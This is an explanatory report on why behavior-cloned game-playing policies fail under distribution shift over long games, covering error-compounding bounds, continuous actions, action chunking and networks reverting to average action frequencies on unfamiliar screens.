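# Why imitation policies fail when a long game changes, and how they can adapt during play

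## Imitation policies and the changes a long game brings

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a task from recordings of someone performing it. For a video game, the recordings hold what a human player saw on the screen and what the player pressed at each moment. Training turns them into a policy: a function, here a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to a choice of action. (The agent is the whole program that plays; the policy is the part that picks the buttons.)

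These policies can play well in situations that appear often in the recordings. Long games are harder for them because ten hours of play bring new regions, enemies and rules, and sometimes the publisher changes the game along the way. The resulting mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets in use is called distribution shift. It can cause a policy that was competent an hour earlier to walk into a wall and keep walking.

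### Training by prediction

Behavior cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning. Many times a second, a recorder stores the current screen $o$ together with the action $a$ that the player took, which yields a dataset of $N$ pairs $(o_1,a_1),\dots,(o_N,a_N)$. A network with adjustable weights $\theta$ takes in a screen and outputs a probability for every available action, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$. Training looks for weights that make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average negative log-likelihood:

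$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

A pair adds about 0.1 to the sum if the network gave the player's action a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gave 1%. Many systems also feed in earlier frames, as Baker, Akkaya and colleagues did in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), so the policy becomes $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$. To play, the program passes the live screen to the network, draws an action from the probabilities, sends it to the game and repeats.

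That formula measures agreement with the player on the screens the player saw, not score, survival or progress. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in live use, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that come up during execution. Coverage here means how many of the game's situations the training data contains, and the number of hours recorded is a poor measure of it.

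Developers usually freeze a policy's weights when training ends. A frozen policy can still react to recent events if its input includes earlier frames, but it cannot learn anything lasting from them. Even a hundred falls from the same ledge leave its weights unchanged. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that a standard cloned policy must choose an action in every state, including states its demonstrations give no information about.

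The early results were poor. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, tested the method on twelve games with only the screen as input. They scaled the scores so that 0% was random play and 100% was the human average. *Ms. Pac-Man* scored under 5% and *Video Pinball* scored below random play. Three other Atari games passed 20%, and one of two *Doom* scenarios passed 30%. The other *Doom* scenario and all six modern games stayed under 15%, with an hour of recordings for each modern game. The agents had clearly learned something, since the one playing *Crypt of the NecroDancer* hit nearby enemies, though it also often threw its weapon away. In the same year, Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*, described a cloned agent that took fifth place in a *Minecraft* competition,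 but its average reward could rise from 9.5 to 13.1 depending on when they stopped training. These results are now out of date. The networks were small, used single frames and had little data. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained on more than 8,300 hours and matched human players in several 3D games, and Zou (2026), in *Lumine 2*, reports an agent that finishes the main storylines of full-length commercial games.

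### An invented example: the cave

In a hypothetical survival game, an agent makes 20 decisions per second. In the recordings it learns from, 99% of play takes place on the surface in daylight and 1% in dark caves. The agent must cross the caves to finish the game.

With 100 hours of recordings there are 7.2 million pairs, of which 72,000, or one hour, come from underground. Suppose that after training the loss averages 0.5 per decision on the surface and 3.0 in the caves, where the policy is close to useless. The overall loss is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 3.0 = 0.525. Making the policy as good in the caves as on the surface would lower this to 0.5, an improvement of less than 5%. A developer who watches only the average will therefore hardly notice the problem, and fixing it does little to reduce the loss that the optimizer minimizes. But in live play, an agent that gets stuck underground spends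 every remaining decision of the run there, so caves can make up most of the game even though they were only 1% of the data.

But an action's rarity in the training data does not by itself predict whether an agent will learn it. In the *Minecraft* recordings that Kanervisto and colleagues used, crafting a wooden pickaxe accounted for about 0.01% of the choices, yet their agents regularly assigned it a probability above one half when they had the materials. The agents did much worse at placing a crafting table, another rare action, and often carried the table around without putting it down. When the researchers hard-coded the crafting steps, the scores of three agents rose by 30%, 37% and 92%.

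### Where the unfamiliar situations come from

Some of these changes come from the agent's own actions, and over thousands of decisions, one departure from the demonstrated play tends to lead to another. In Klask, a tabletop game, each player steers a peg around a board to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes a policy cloned from 80,000 time steps of human play that followed the ball sensibly until a collision pushed its peg into a part of the board that the demonstrators never visited. The policy could not recover and drifted to the wall, although the game itself had not changed. Adding synthetic expert data did not help. Performance showed no statistically significant change from 80,000 steps up to 5 million, presumably because more expert play adds few examples of getting out of trouble. Games with random combat push agents off the demonstrated path even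 when they make no mistake, a difficulty that Schäfer, Cao and colleagues (2023) note for *Minecraft Dungeons* in *Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games*.

Progress also brings change, because an agent that does well can reach a level, biome or mode that the data barely contains, like the caves. Even a modest rearrangement can hurt performance. *HackAtari* (2024), a toolkit that modifies Atari games, includes a version of *Ms. Pac-Man* with the maze walls moved, and trained agents scored lower on it. Those agents had learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error for reward, so the result applies to cloned policies only by analogy. Agents can sometimes cope with new territory. The agent in *Lumine* (2025) found its way to a region of *Genshin Impact* that was absent from its training and completed the first hour-long mission there, plausibly because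 the region looked different but mostly required kinds of walking, climbing and fighting already in the data.

The game's software can also change. While OpenAI was building its agent for the online battle game *Dota 2*, the publisher Valve kept releasing versions with changed mechanics, heroes, items and maps. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the team moved the agent to a new version eight days before its match against the world champions, which was possible only because they continued training the existing agent. A single patch can change several things at once. The *Cyberpunk 2077* update that Joshua (2026) describes in *Cyberpunk 2077 Update 2.5 Edgerunners 2* adds quests, the ability to wield two weapons, and a new version of the image-upscaling technology DLSS.

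The change may also come from outside the game. Yue and colleagues found that their policy did much better on recorded data than in live play, and traced the gap to the video pipeline. The training frames had gone through lossy compression, unlike the live frames. The training code and the live code also used different functions to shrink the image. A person could not tell the resized images apart, but the network's outputs differed. Making the two functions match bit for bit reduced the problem.

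Not everyone would call all of these distribution shift. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the term for cases where some mechanism that generates the experience has changed, such as the rules or the rendering. On their definition, a policy that reaches a situation its data never covered has a coverage gap, and the caves would be one too. This report uses the wider sense, which is common in work on imitation, but the distinction matters in practice. If the program hasn't changed, the old recordings remain valid and more recordings of the places they missed would help, whereas after a patch some of the old recordings may be wrong.

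### The picture, the dynamics and the right action

To understand how a shift changed the policy's task, a developer needs to know more than where the shift came from. It helps to identify which probability distribution changed, using $o$ for the current observation, $a$ for the action and $o'$ for the next observation.

In a visual shift, $p(o)$ changes because the policy receives different images, but the rules and the right actions stay the same. Recoloring the objects in an Atari game is a purely visual shift. So is the robotics example in *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), where a policy that imitates a human demonstrator works on tables of familiar colors but fails at the same task on a table of a very different color.

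A dynamics shift is a change in $p(o' \mid o, a)$. The same action on the same screen now has a different result. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, built a version of *Pong* in which the opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball is traveling toward the agent. The agent's job, getting its paddle to the ball, is no harder than before. Across 17 Atari games with changes of this sort and changes of color, every type of agent they tested lost a significant part of its score, while human players adapted far better. (These agents too had learned from reward.)

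The remaining possibility is that the expert's own $p(a \mid o)$ changes, so that a skilled player would now respond differently to the same screen. *Phantom Liberty*, the expansion to *Cyberpunk 2077*, has a mission that turns the game into horror. As Łysoń (2026) explains in *W tamtej chwili Redzi celowo złamali zasady Cyberpunka 2077*, the designers wanted to frighten players who had spent dozens of hours becoming strong enough to beat whole groups of enemies easily. A skilled player who would have attacked a hostile machine earlier in the game would hide from this one. The picture has also changed, however, since this machine looks like no earlier enemy. A purer case is a corridor that the player follows to the objective and must later walk in the opposite direction to leave. The correct key for the same frame is then different, because the goal has changed and the frame does not show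 it.

Real changes often combine these. If a patch shortens the character's jump, the dynamics change, and the right action at the edge of a wide gap probably changes too, from jumping to looking for a bridge. Goel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learned only on dry, sunny roads and then meets a blizzard, which changes both what the car sees and how well its tires grip.

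Watching $p(o)$ alone is also unsafe, because it can hold steady while other things change. Wibowo and colleagues construct a small example. At first, an agent starts 70% of its runs on the left, and a camera reports its side correctly. Later, the agent starts only 30% of its runs there, and the camera swaps left and right. The camera shows "left" at the start of 70% of runs in both cases, so neither change can be detected from the pictures alone until the agent moves.

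The distinction matters most when someone proposes a better visual encoder, the part of the network that condenses millions of pixel values into a short list of features for the rest of the network to act on. A better encoder can be enough to handle a visual shift. In the table example, features insensitive to color let the policy work on tables of other colors. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that encoders pre-trained on large image collections held up much better under severe visual changes than encoders that learned from scratch. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), features from DINOv2, a widely used pre-trained encoder, removed much of the sensitivity to lighting, sky and the look of objects, but every agent still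 depended to some extent on surface appearance.

An encoder alone cannot fix the other two. If the right action changes while the input stays the same, any fixed encoder produces the same features as before, and the frozen layers behind it produce the same action probabilities. If the dynamics change, the policy will still time its jump for the old gravity, even though the features may describe the scene perfectly. In the cave, a good encoder might give a dim passage nearly the same features as a ravine in daylight, so the walking learned on the surface carries over. But if getting through also requires lighting a torch, which nobody does on the surface at noon, the policy can learn that only from that one hour of underground recordings.

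## How small errors grow over a long game

An agent can end up in situations its recordings never covered, one wrong action at a time, even if nobody sends it into the caves. The risk depends on the horizon, which is the number of decisions in one run of the game.

### The quadratic bound

The classical result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let $T$ be the horizon, and let every decision cost between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean a decision that makes no progress. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run played by the policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the expert who made the recordings. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then

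$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The argument is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance of a disagreement at step $t$ of the expert's run. These chances average to $\varepsilon$, so they sum to $T\varepsilon$. Now let the policy play from the same starting point. Until its first mistake it does exactly what the expert would do, so it stays in states the expert visits, and the chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the error rate says nothing about how it will act. In the worst case each of the $T-t+1$ decisions from step $t$ onward costs 1. Adding up the possibilities gives

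$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon.$$

A classifier that labels $T$ unrelated photographs with the same error rate makes only $T\varepsilon$ mistakes on average. The extra factor of $T$ appears because a wrong action changes the policy's next inputs.

An example by Kääriäinen, cited in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), shows that the worst case can happen. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own last output. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a sequence of 1,000 items, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 284 wrong outputs, compared with a naive estimate of one.

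### An hour of play, and the value of recovering

At 20 decisions per second, an hour of play contains 72,000 decisions. Suppose the policy errs on one decision in 100,000, independently each time, so $\varepsilon = 0.00001$. The chance of getting through the hour without a mistake is $(1-0.00001)^{72{,}000}$, or about 49%. What a mistake costs depends on whether the agent can undo it:

| | One hour | Ten hours |
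|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 72,000 | 720,000 |
| Chance of no mistake | 49% | 0.07% |
| Average loss if the first mistake ends all progress | 17 minutes | 8.6 hours |
| Average loss if each mistake takes two seconds to undo | 1.4 seconds | 14 seconds |

The quadratic bound allows a loss of up to 51,840 decisions, or 43 minutes, in the first hour. This is more than the 17 minutes in the table because the last step of the derivation treats every mistake as if it came at the start. Beyond about 83 minutes, $T^2\varepsilon$ is larger than $T$, the total number of decisions in the run, so the bound is uninformative.

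Ross and colleagues also proved a version for games where mistakes can be undone. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine that the policy plays the first $t$ steps and the expert plays the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the result only if the policy errs at that step, and then by at most $u$. Moving it all the way from the start of the run to the end takes $T$ such changes, so

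$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon'.$$

If the expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows only linearly with the horizon. If a wrong action is irreversible, like selling the only key to a door, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the loss again grows quadratically.

However, $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate on the states that the policy itself visits, while behavior cloning only measures errors on the expert's states. For the Klask agent from the previous section, $u$ was probably small, since a person could have steered the peg back into play, but $\varepsilon'$ was not small. To address this mismatch, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, in which the expert provides the right action for states the policy has reached.

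### Why a longer game need not need more data

For over a decade, many researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that plain cloning scales badly with task length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this conclusion was too strong. The paper studied cloning on $n$ complete recorded runs with the log loss, the training objective from the previous section.

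Their analysis compares whole runs instead of single decisions. Let $\tau$ stand for one complete run, with every state and action in it, and let $P^{\pi}(\tau)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ produces that run. The squared Hellinger distance between the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ and the expert is

$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\big)=\sum_{\tau}\Big(\sqrt{P^{\hat\pi}(\tau)}-\sqrt{P^{\pi^*}(\tau)}\Big)^2.$$

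It is 0 when both produce the same runs equally often, and 2 when no run is possible under both. Write $V(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a run and $R$ for the largest total a run can earn. If the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always acts the same way in the same state, then

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;4R\,D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\big).$$

Minimizing the log loss is the same as finding the policy that makes the recorded runs most likely, so standard statistical results limit the Hellinger distance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the lost reward is at most $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. The horizon does not appear in this bound, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the network could represent.

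The proof works by counting the runs in which the policy and the expert ever disagree. Such a run loses at most $R$, however early the disagreement comes. The policy and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so runs with a disagreement are equally common whichever of the two is playing. The proof therefore doesn't depend on what the policy does after its first mistake.

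This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. Suppose one policy errs on every decision in 1% of runs and never in the others, while another errs on a random 1% of decisions across all runs. Both have $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but the first loses at most 1% of the reward, while the second makes a mistake in nearly every long run. A bound based only on $\varepsilon$ has to allow for the worse policy, whereas the Hellinger distance differs between the two.

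The guarantee does need several assumptions, and a long commercial game strains some of them:

- The network can represent the expert exactly, which theorists call realizability. A network that sees only the last few seconds of play cannot represent a player who is acting on a conversation from two hours ago.
- The total reward stays within a fixed range $R$ however long the run is. A single point for finishing the game qualifies. A point for every second of useful play does not, because $R$ then grows with $T$, and so does the bound.
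- The policy uses the same weights at every step, as nearly all neural policies do. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, and the quadratic growth returns when there is reward at every step.
- The expert is deterministic. People aren't, and for an expert with some randomness the loss shrinks in general only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many runs. With a fixed $R$ this still doesn't depend on the horizon.
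- The recorded runs are independent samples of the game the agent will play, with the same rules and the same mix of starting points, and training actually finds the policy with the lowest loss.

Realizability, the assumption that the network can represent the expert's policy, is probably the weakest point for games. Suppose even the best policy the network can represent disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ of decisions. Foster and colleagues note that the guarantee for cloning that simply counts errors then contains a term $R\,T\,\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$, which grows with the horizon $T$ and cannot be removed by adding data. A stricter measure of the mismatch gives a guarantee without $T$, but the network must then come close to the expert over entire runs. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) adds that a learner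 with unlimited computation could avoid this amplification of error, while efficient algorithms can reduce it only up to a limit.

The formula also measures data in complete runs, not hours. A network with just 45 weights of 32 bits each can represent at most about $e^{1000}$ policies. For that many policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound gives no guarantee until demonstrators have recorded about 8,000 complete runs. Real networks have millions of weights or more and learn from far less data than such counting suggests, so the result is more useful for understanding scaling than for forecasting.

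The experiments fit the theory, including its limits. Foster and colleagues trained experts by reinforcement learning, recorded them, and gave each clone the same network architecture as its expert, which guarantees realizability. In the Atari game *BeamRider* and in Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the clone's loss did not grow with longer runs once they normalized the reward. It did grow on a bracket-matching task, because longer sequences required a more complex expert. A ten-hour game that keeps adding enemies and rules seems closer to the bracket-matching task than to *BeamRider*, which requires much the same play in the tenth minute as in the first.

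*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies imitation learning when the expert's feedback is noisy. The guarantee for its algorithm, NAIL, again contains a factor of the horizon. Removing that factor requires an extra condition and a different procedure, whose guarantee worsens in proportion to the number of candidate policies.

### When actions are continuous

All of this assumes that the policy can match the expert's action exactly most of the time. It can when it chooses between keys, but with a thumbstick or a steering wheel it will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner's average error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ while the chance of an exact match stays at zero. The earlier proofs count exact matches, so they give no useful guarantee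 in this case.

Their main result is a lower bound. They constructed a family of control problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and disturbances die out on their own. Yet for any learner that outputs a similarly simple policy, some problem in the family makes the expected extra cost at least

$$C\,\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\;1/(ML^2)\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the error achievable on the expert's own states with $n$ recordings, $C$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how sharply the policy's output can change. At 20 decisions per second, $1.05^T$ doubles about every 0.7 seconds and reaches 130 after five seconds, though the cost stops growing at the ceiling.

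A one-dimensional example conveys the idea. Let $x_t$ be how far a vehicle is from the center of the road, and suppose it moves according to $x_{t+1} = \xi\rho x_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is the steering, $\rho$ is slightly above 1, and $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The expert is always at $x=0$, so the recordings reveal nothing about $\xi$. A policy that steers in proportion to its position, $u_t = kx_t$, multiplies its deviation at each step by $k+\rho$ in one case and by $k-\rho$ in the other. Whatever $k$ is, at least one of these factors has a size of $\rho$ or more, and a tiny initial error grows exponentially. (This toy vehicle is unstable even without steering. The actual theorem needs a more elaborate construction, because there the system settles down if left alone.)

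When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on their hard example, the policies performed worse in live use while their validation loss fell. Random actions eventually did better than every policy that had learned from the expert, because the system corrected the random disturbances by itself. For systems that are unstable without control, they proved that the error can grow like $2^T$, up to a ceiling, for every algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings, even if the policy remembers the whole run.

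These are worst cases, and they are little evidence of how common such systems are in games. Many game agents also avoid continuous actions by dividing mouse movement into bins, which introduces a rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that if the dynamics are stable and the policies change smoothly, a rounding error of $\varepsilon_q$ adds at most about $T^2\varepsilon_q$ to the loss. This bound is again quadratic, but far from exponential. Cao and Xie also constructed a case where a learned set of representative actions had a tiny average error on the expert's data but still lost a constant fraction of the reward in use. Simple binning did better in their analysis because it keeps nearby actions close together after rounding.

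### Action chunking and noisy demonstrations

Roboticists had already found practices that limit these errors. One is action chunking, in which the policy observes the system once, predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks remove the exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback and the policy would stabilize the dynamics it implicitly assumes. The error over a whole run is then at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, and the constant doesn't depend on the length of the run. The policy can't react wrongly to its own small deviation while it carries out a chunk, so the deviation has time to fade. Predicting a long sequence but executing only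 its first action does not give this protection.

In an unstable system, chunking makes things worse, and Zhang and colleagues found it disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Adding noise to some of the demonstrations helps instead. Software adds random noise to the expert's actions as it executes them but records the actions the expert intended, so the data shows how the expert corrects small deviations. With half of the runs noisy and half clean, the error grows at most linearly with the horizon, provided that the dynamics and the policies are smooth and the expert itself recovers from disturbances. This doesn't contradict the $2^T$ result, which covers only learning from undisturbed recordings. On HalfCheetah, noisy recordings collected in a single round did about as well as DAgger.

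Why chunking helps is still under study. The usual explanation was that fewer decisions mean fewer chances to err. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with delayed policies, which make a decision at every step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated robot tasks, ordinary single-step policies succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2%, and delayed policies 94.0%. Delayed policies make as many decisions as ordinary ones, so fewer decisions can't be the reason. Earlier observations contain less accumulated error, so they look more like the training data. In the paper's theory for smooth, deterministic dynamics, worst-case error growth falls from $2^T$ to $(k+1)^{T/k}$ for both chunks and delays of $k$ steps. With $k=10$, that is a factor of about 1.27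 per step instead of 2.

Human pauses were also part of the explanation. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators stopped briefly at the handle. A policy given only the current image has no record of how long it has waited, so at each step it has some probability of moving and otherwise keeps waiting. But delay doesn't account for everything. On a difficult tool-hanging task, chunking succeeded 75.2% of the time and delay only 51.6%. Choosing the delay at random raised success to 71.8%, which suggests that chunking also benefits from combining predictions made at different times.

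The experiments used robots, so it is uncertain how much of this carries over to games. At 20 decisions per second, a chunk of ten actions means the policy plays for half a second without reacting to anything new. That is probably harmless on an open field but risky on a narrow ledge or in a fight.

### Regions without any recordings

Every guarantee in this section for learning from recordings is an average over the situations that the demonstrators produced. Suppose one recorded run in a hundred started beside a cave and went through it. A policy that copies the other 99 perfectly but always fails in the cave loses at most 1% of the available reward, averaged over runs like the recorded ones. If the developer then starts every run beside the cave, the policy can lose all of the reward without contradicting any of these guarantees.

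Even this weak protection disappears in regions the recordings don't cover. Suppose two policies act identically everywhere the demonstrators went, but in a region no demonstrator entered, one finds the exit and the other walks into a wall. They have the same training loss and the same loss on held-out recordings. Their Hellinger distance from the expert is also the same, because runs that enter the region have zero probability under the expert. Foster and colleagues' bound can limit how often a policy strays into such a region by mistake, but not how badly it plays there. If a new chapter or a patch sends every run into the region, the recordings no longer represent the game and the bound does not apply.

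Noisy demonstrations don't help either in a biome that nobody has recorded, because they only show how to return from a few steps off a recorded path. Chunking changes how the policy uses its predictions but adds no information about which actions are right. In such a biome, the policy's behavior depends on how its network extrapolates from the screens in its training data.

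## What a network does when the screen is unfamiliar

In a biome missing from its training recordings, a policy still outputs a probability for every action many times a second. Its play can look random, with the agent wandering, turning for no visible reason and bumping into things. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs to image and text networks became less familiar, the predictions tended to move toward one fixed output. Many researchers had expected erratic, overconfident predictions instead.

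### The best guess without looking

That output is usually close to the optimal constant solution, the best single prediction a network could make without seeing its input. For $N$ training examples with correct outputs $y_i$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$, it is

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

The inputs don't appear in the formula, so the result depends only on the loss and on how often each answer occurs in the data. With squared error, for example, the result is the average of the $y_i$.

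In behavior cloning, the correct outputs are the recorded actions and the loss is the negative log-likelihood. Let $p(a)$ be the fraction of recorded decisions in which the player chose action $a$, and let $q(a)$ be the probability that a constant policy gives it. The average loss is then

$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the recorded actions are and does not depend on $q$. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $q$ is from $p$. It is never negative and is zero only when $q=p$, so the best constant policy reproduces the overall action frequencies in the recordings. A policy that has fully reverted presses each key as often as the players did on average, whatever the screen shows.

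### Five actions in a cave

Suppose the survival game with the caves has only five actions, and the players moved forward 60% of the time, turned left 15%, turned right 15%, jumped 8% and attacked 2%. The agent enters a cave so unfamiliar that its policy reverts completely to these frequencies.

If the program samples from the probabilities, an average second of 20 decisions contains 12 steps forward, three turns each way and one or two jumps, with an attack about every 2.5 seconds. The left and right turns cancel only on average, so the agent wanders. If each turn is 10 degrees, its heading after ten seconds has a standard deviation of about 77 degrees. It also can't do anything that requires repeating one action many times. If breaking a rock takes 20 attacks in a row, the chance of starting such a run at any given moment is $0.02^{20}$, or about $10^{-34}$.

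If the program instead always takes the most probable action, the agent walks forward until it hits a wall and then keeps walking. A developer could easily mistake these for two different failures, although the network's output is the same in both.

Neither agent is choosing uniformly at random. The entropy of the five frequencies is

$$-(0.60\ln 0.60 + 2\times 0.15\ln 0.15 + 0.08\ln 0.08 + 0.02\ln 0.02) \approx 1.16 \text{ nats},$$

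compared with $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats for a uniform choice. (A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural.) The agent's actions are about as unpredictable as a choice among 3.2 equally likely ones.

The fallback can be worse than choosing actions uniformly at random. Suppose skilled players in the caves attack half the time to break rock, jump 40% of the time and walk forward 10% of the time. The reverted policy's average loss there is $0.5\times3.91+0.4\times2.53+0.1\times0.51$, or about 3.0, which matches the cave loss assumed earlier. A uniform policy's loss would be 1.61.

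### How the researchers measured the drift

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered or unfamiliar versions of the same material. Networks trained on photographs of objects were tested on sketches and artistic renditions of them. Other tests used blurred faces, skin images from patients in different countries, and Amazon reviews by different users. The image networks were convolutional, and the text network was a transformer called DistilBERT.

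The networks used three loss functions. Classifiers minimized cross-entropy, the same log loss used in behavior cloning. Other networks predicted the reward for each possible answer and minimized squared error. A third group predicted a number, such as a person's age, and a standard deviation expressing uncertainty, and minimized the Gaussian negative log-likelihood.

To measure novelty, the team trained a discriminator, a simple model that predicts whether an input came from the training set or the test set. For images, this was a linear classifier on features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, with equal numbers of examples from the two sets. The novelty score is the average probability that the discriminator assigns to test inputs being from the test set. A score of 0.5 means it cannot distinguish the two sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

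The distance from the constant solution was the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{constant}}(y))$ for the cross-entropy and Gaussian networks, and the squared difference for the reward predictors. In the cave example, a policy that gives jumping 96% probability and every other action 1% at a familiar ledge is 2.28 nats from the constant solution, and a policy that has fully reverted is at zero.

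The distance fell as the novelty score rose, fairly consistently across the datasets, losses and architectures. The Gaussian networks predicted larger standard deviations on unfamiliar inputs, as reversion implies. A simpler explanation, that unfamiliar inputs just make all of a network's outputs smaller, could account for the classifiers' results but not for this increase.

Both measurements can mislead when applied to a game. A discriminator could easily separate a batch of cave screens from training data that is 99% surface play, so the caves would score close to 1 even for a policy that played them perfectly. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for any test set that is a distinctive subset of the training data. They also warn that the distance is informative only if the sets being compared have a similar mix of correct answers. On an open field, a competent policy that gives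 forward a 96% probability is only 0.37 nats from the constant solution, because forward is the most common action.

### How the signal fades

Each layer of a network multiplies its input features $\phi_i$ by a weight matrix $W_i$, adds a bias vector $b_i$ and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$\phi_{i+1} = \sigma(W_i\phi_i + b_i).$$

The term $W_i\phi_i$ depends on the screen, while $b_i$ is the same for every screen. Training tends to produce weight matrices that respond strongly to a few directions in feature space, mostly those that the training inputs occupy. For example, a matrix that doubles the first of two features and multiplies the second by 0.1 turns a familiar feature vector $(5,0)$ into $(10,0)$, which has length 10. An unfamiliar vector $(3,4)$ also has length 5, but it becomes $(6,0.4)$, which has length about 6. If three layers in a row each pass on 60% as much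 signal as they would for a familiar input, about 22% is left after the third.

Kang and colleagues tested the steps of this explanation on handwritten digits and small photographs, adding more and more rotation or noise. As the images became stranger, a smaller share of the feature vector lay along the weight matrix's main directions. The product $W_i\phi_i$ shrank in the later layers, and the shrinkage grew with depth. The researchers then computed what the final layers would output from their biases alone, and the result closely matched the optimal constant solution. They saw similar trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in small networks with and without normalization layers, which rescale features.

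They also proved results for an idealized case in which a deep network learns to separate two classes through infinitely small training steps. If the network is deep and wide enough, each weight matrix comes close to having rank one, so it responds to essentially one direction, and features outside that direction shrink toward zero. If the last layer has a bias, the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels ($+1$ or $-1$) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias approximates the constant solution if those examples have the same class mix as the whole dataset, which the proof does not guarantee.

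The cave shows what partial fading would do. Suppose there is a wall ahead and a passage on the left. The biases alone would produce the five frequencies above. At full strength, the signal from the screen subtracts 3 from the score for forward and adds 3 to the score for left, before the network converts the scores into probabilities. Weakening that signal without changing its direction gives:

| Strength of the signal | Forward | Left | Most probable action |
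|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 91% | Left |
| 50% | 13% | 64% | Left |
| 25% | 33% | 37% | Left |
| 10% | 50% | 23% | Forward |
| 0% | 60% | 15% | Forward |

Forward scores higher than left once the signal strength drops below about 23%. The features still indicate the passage, but too weakly to outweigh the biases. An agent that samples its actions gets gradually worse as the signal fades, whereas one that always takes the top-scoring action turns correctly until the threshold and then walks into the wall.

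### Networks that don't revert

Some unfamiliar inputs have the opposite effect. Kang and colleagues altered digit images with an adversarial method, which changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. The outputs moved further from the constant solution and the features grew larger, probably because the method had aligned the features with the network's weights.

Reversion can also fail without a deliberate attack. A network that estimated age from photographs reverted to its default prediction when the researchers blurred the faces, but predicted higher ages when they added impulse noise, which scatters corrupted pixels over the image. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Similarly, a game policy could confidently attack a cave wall whose texture resembles a familiar enemy.

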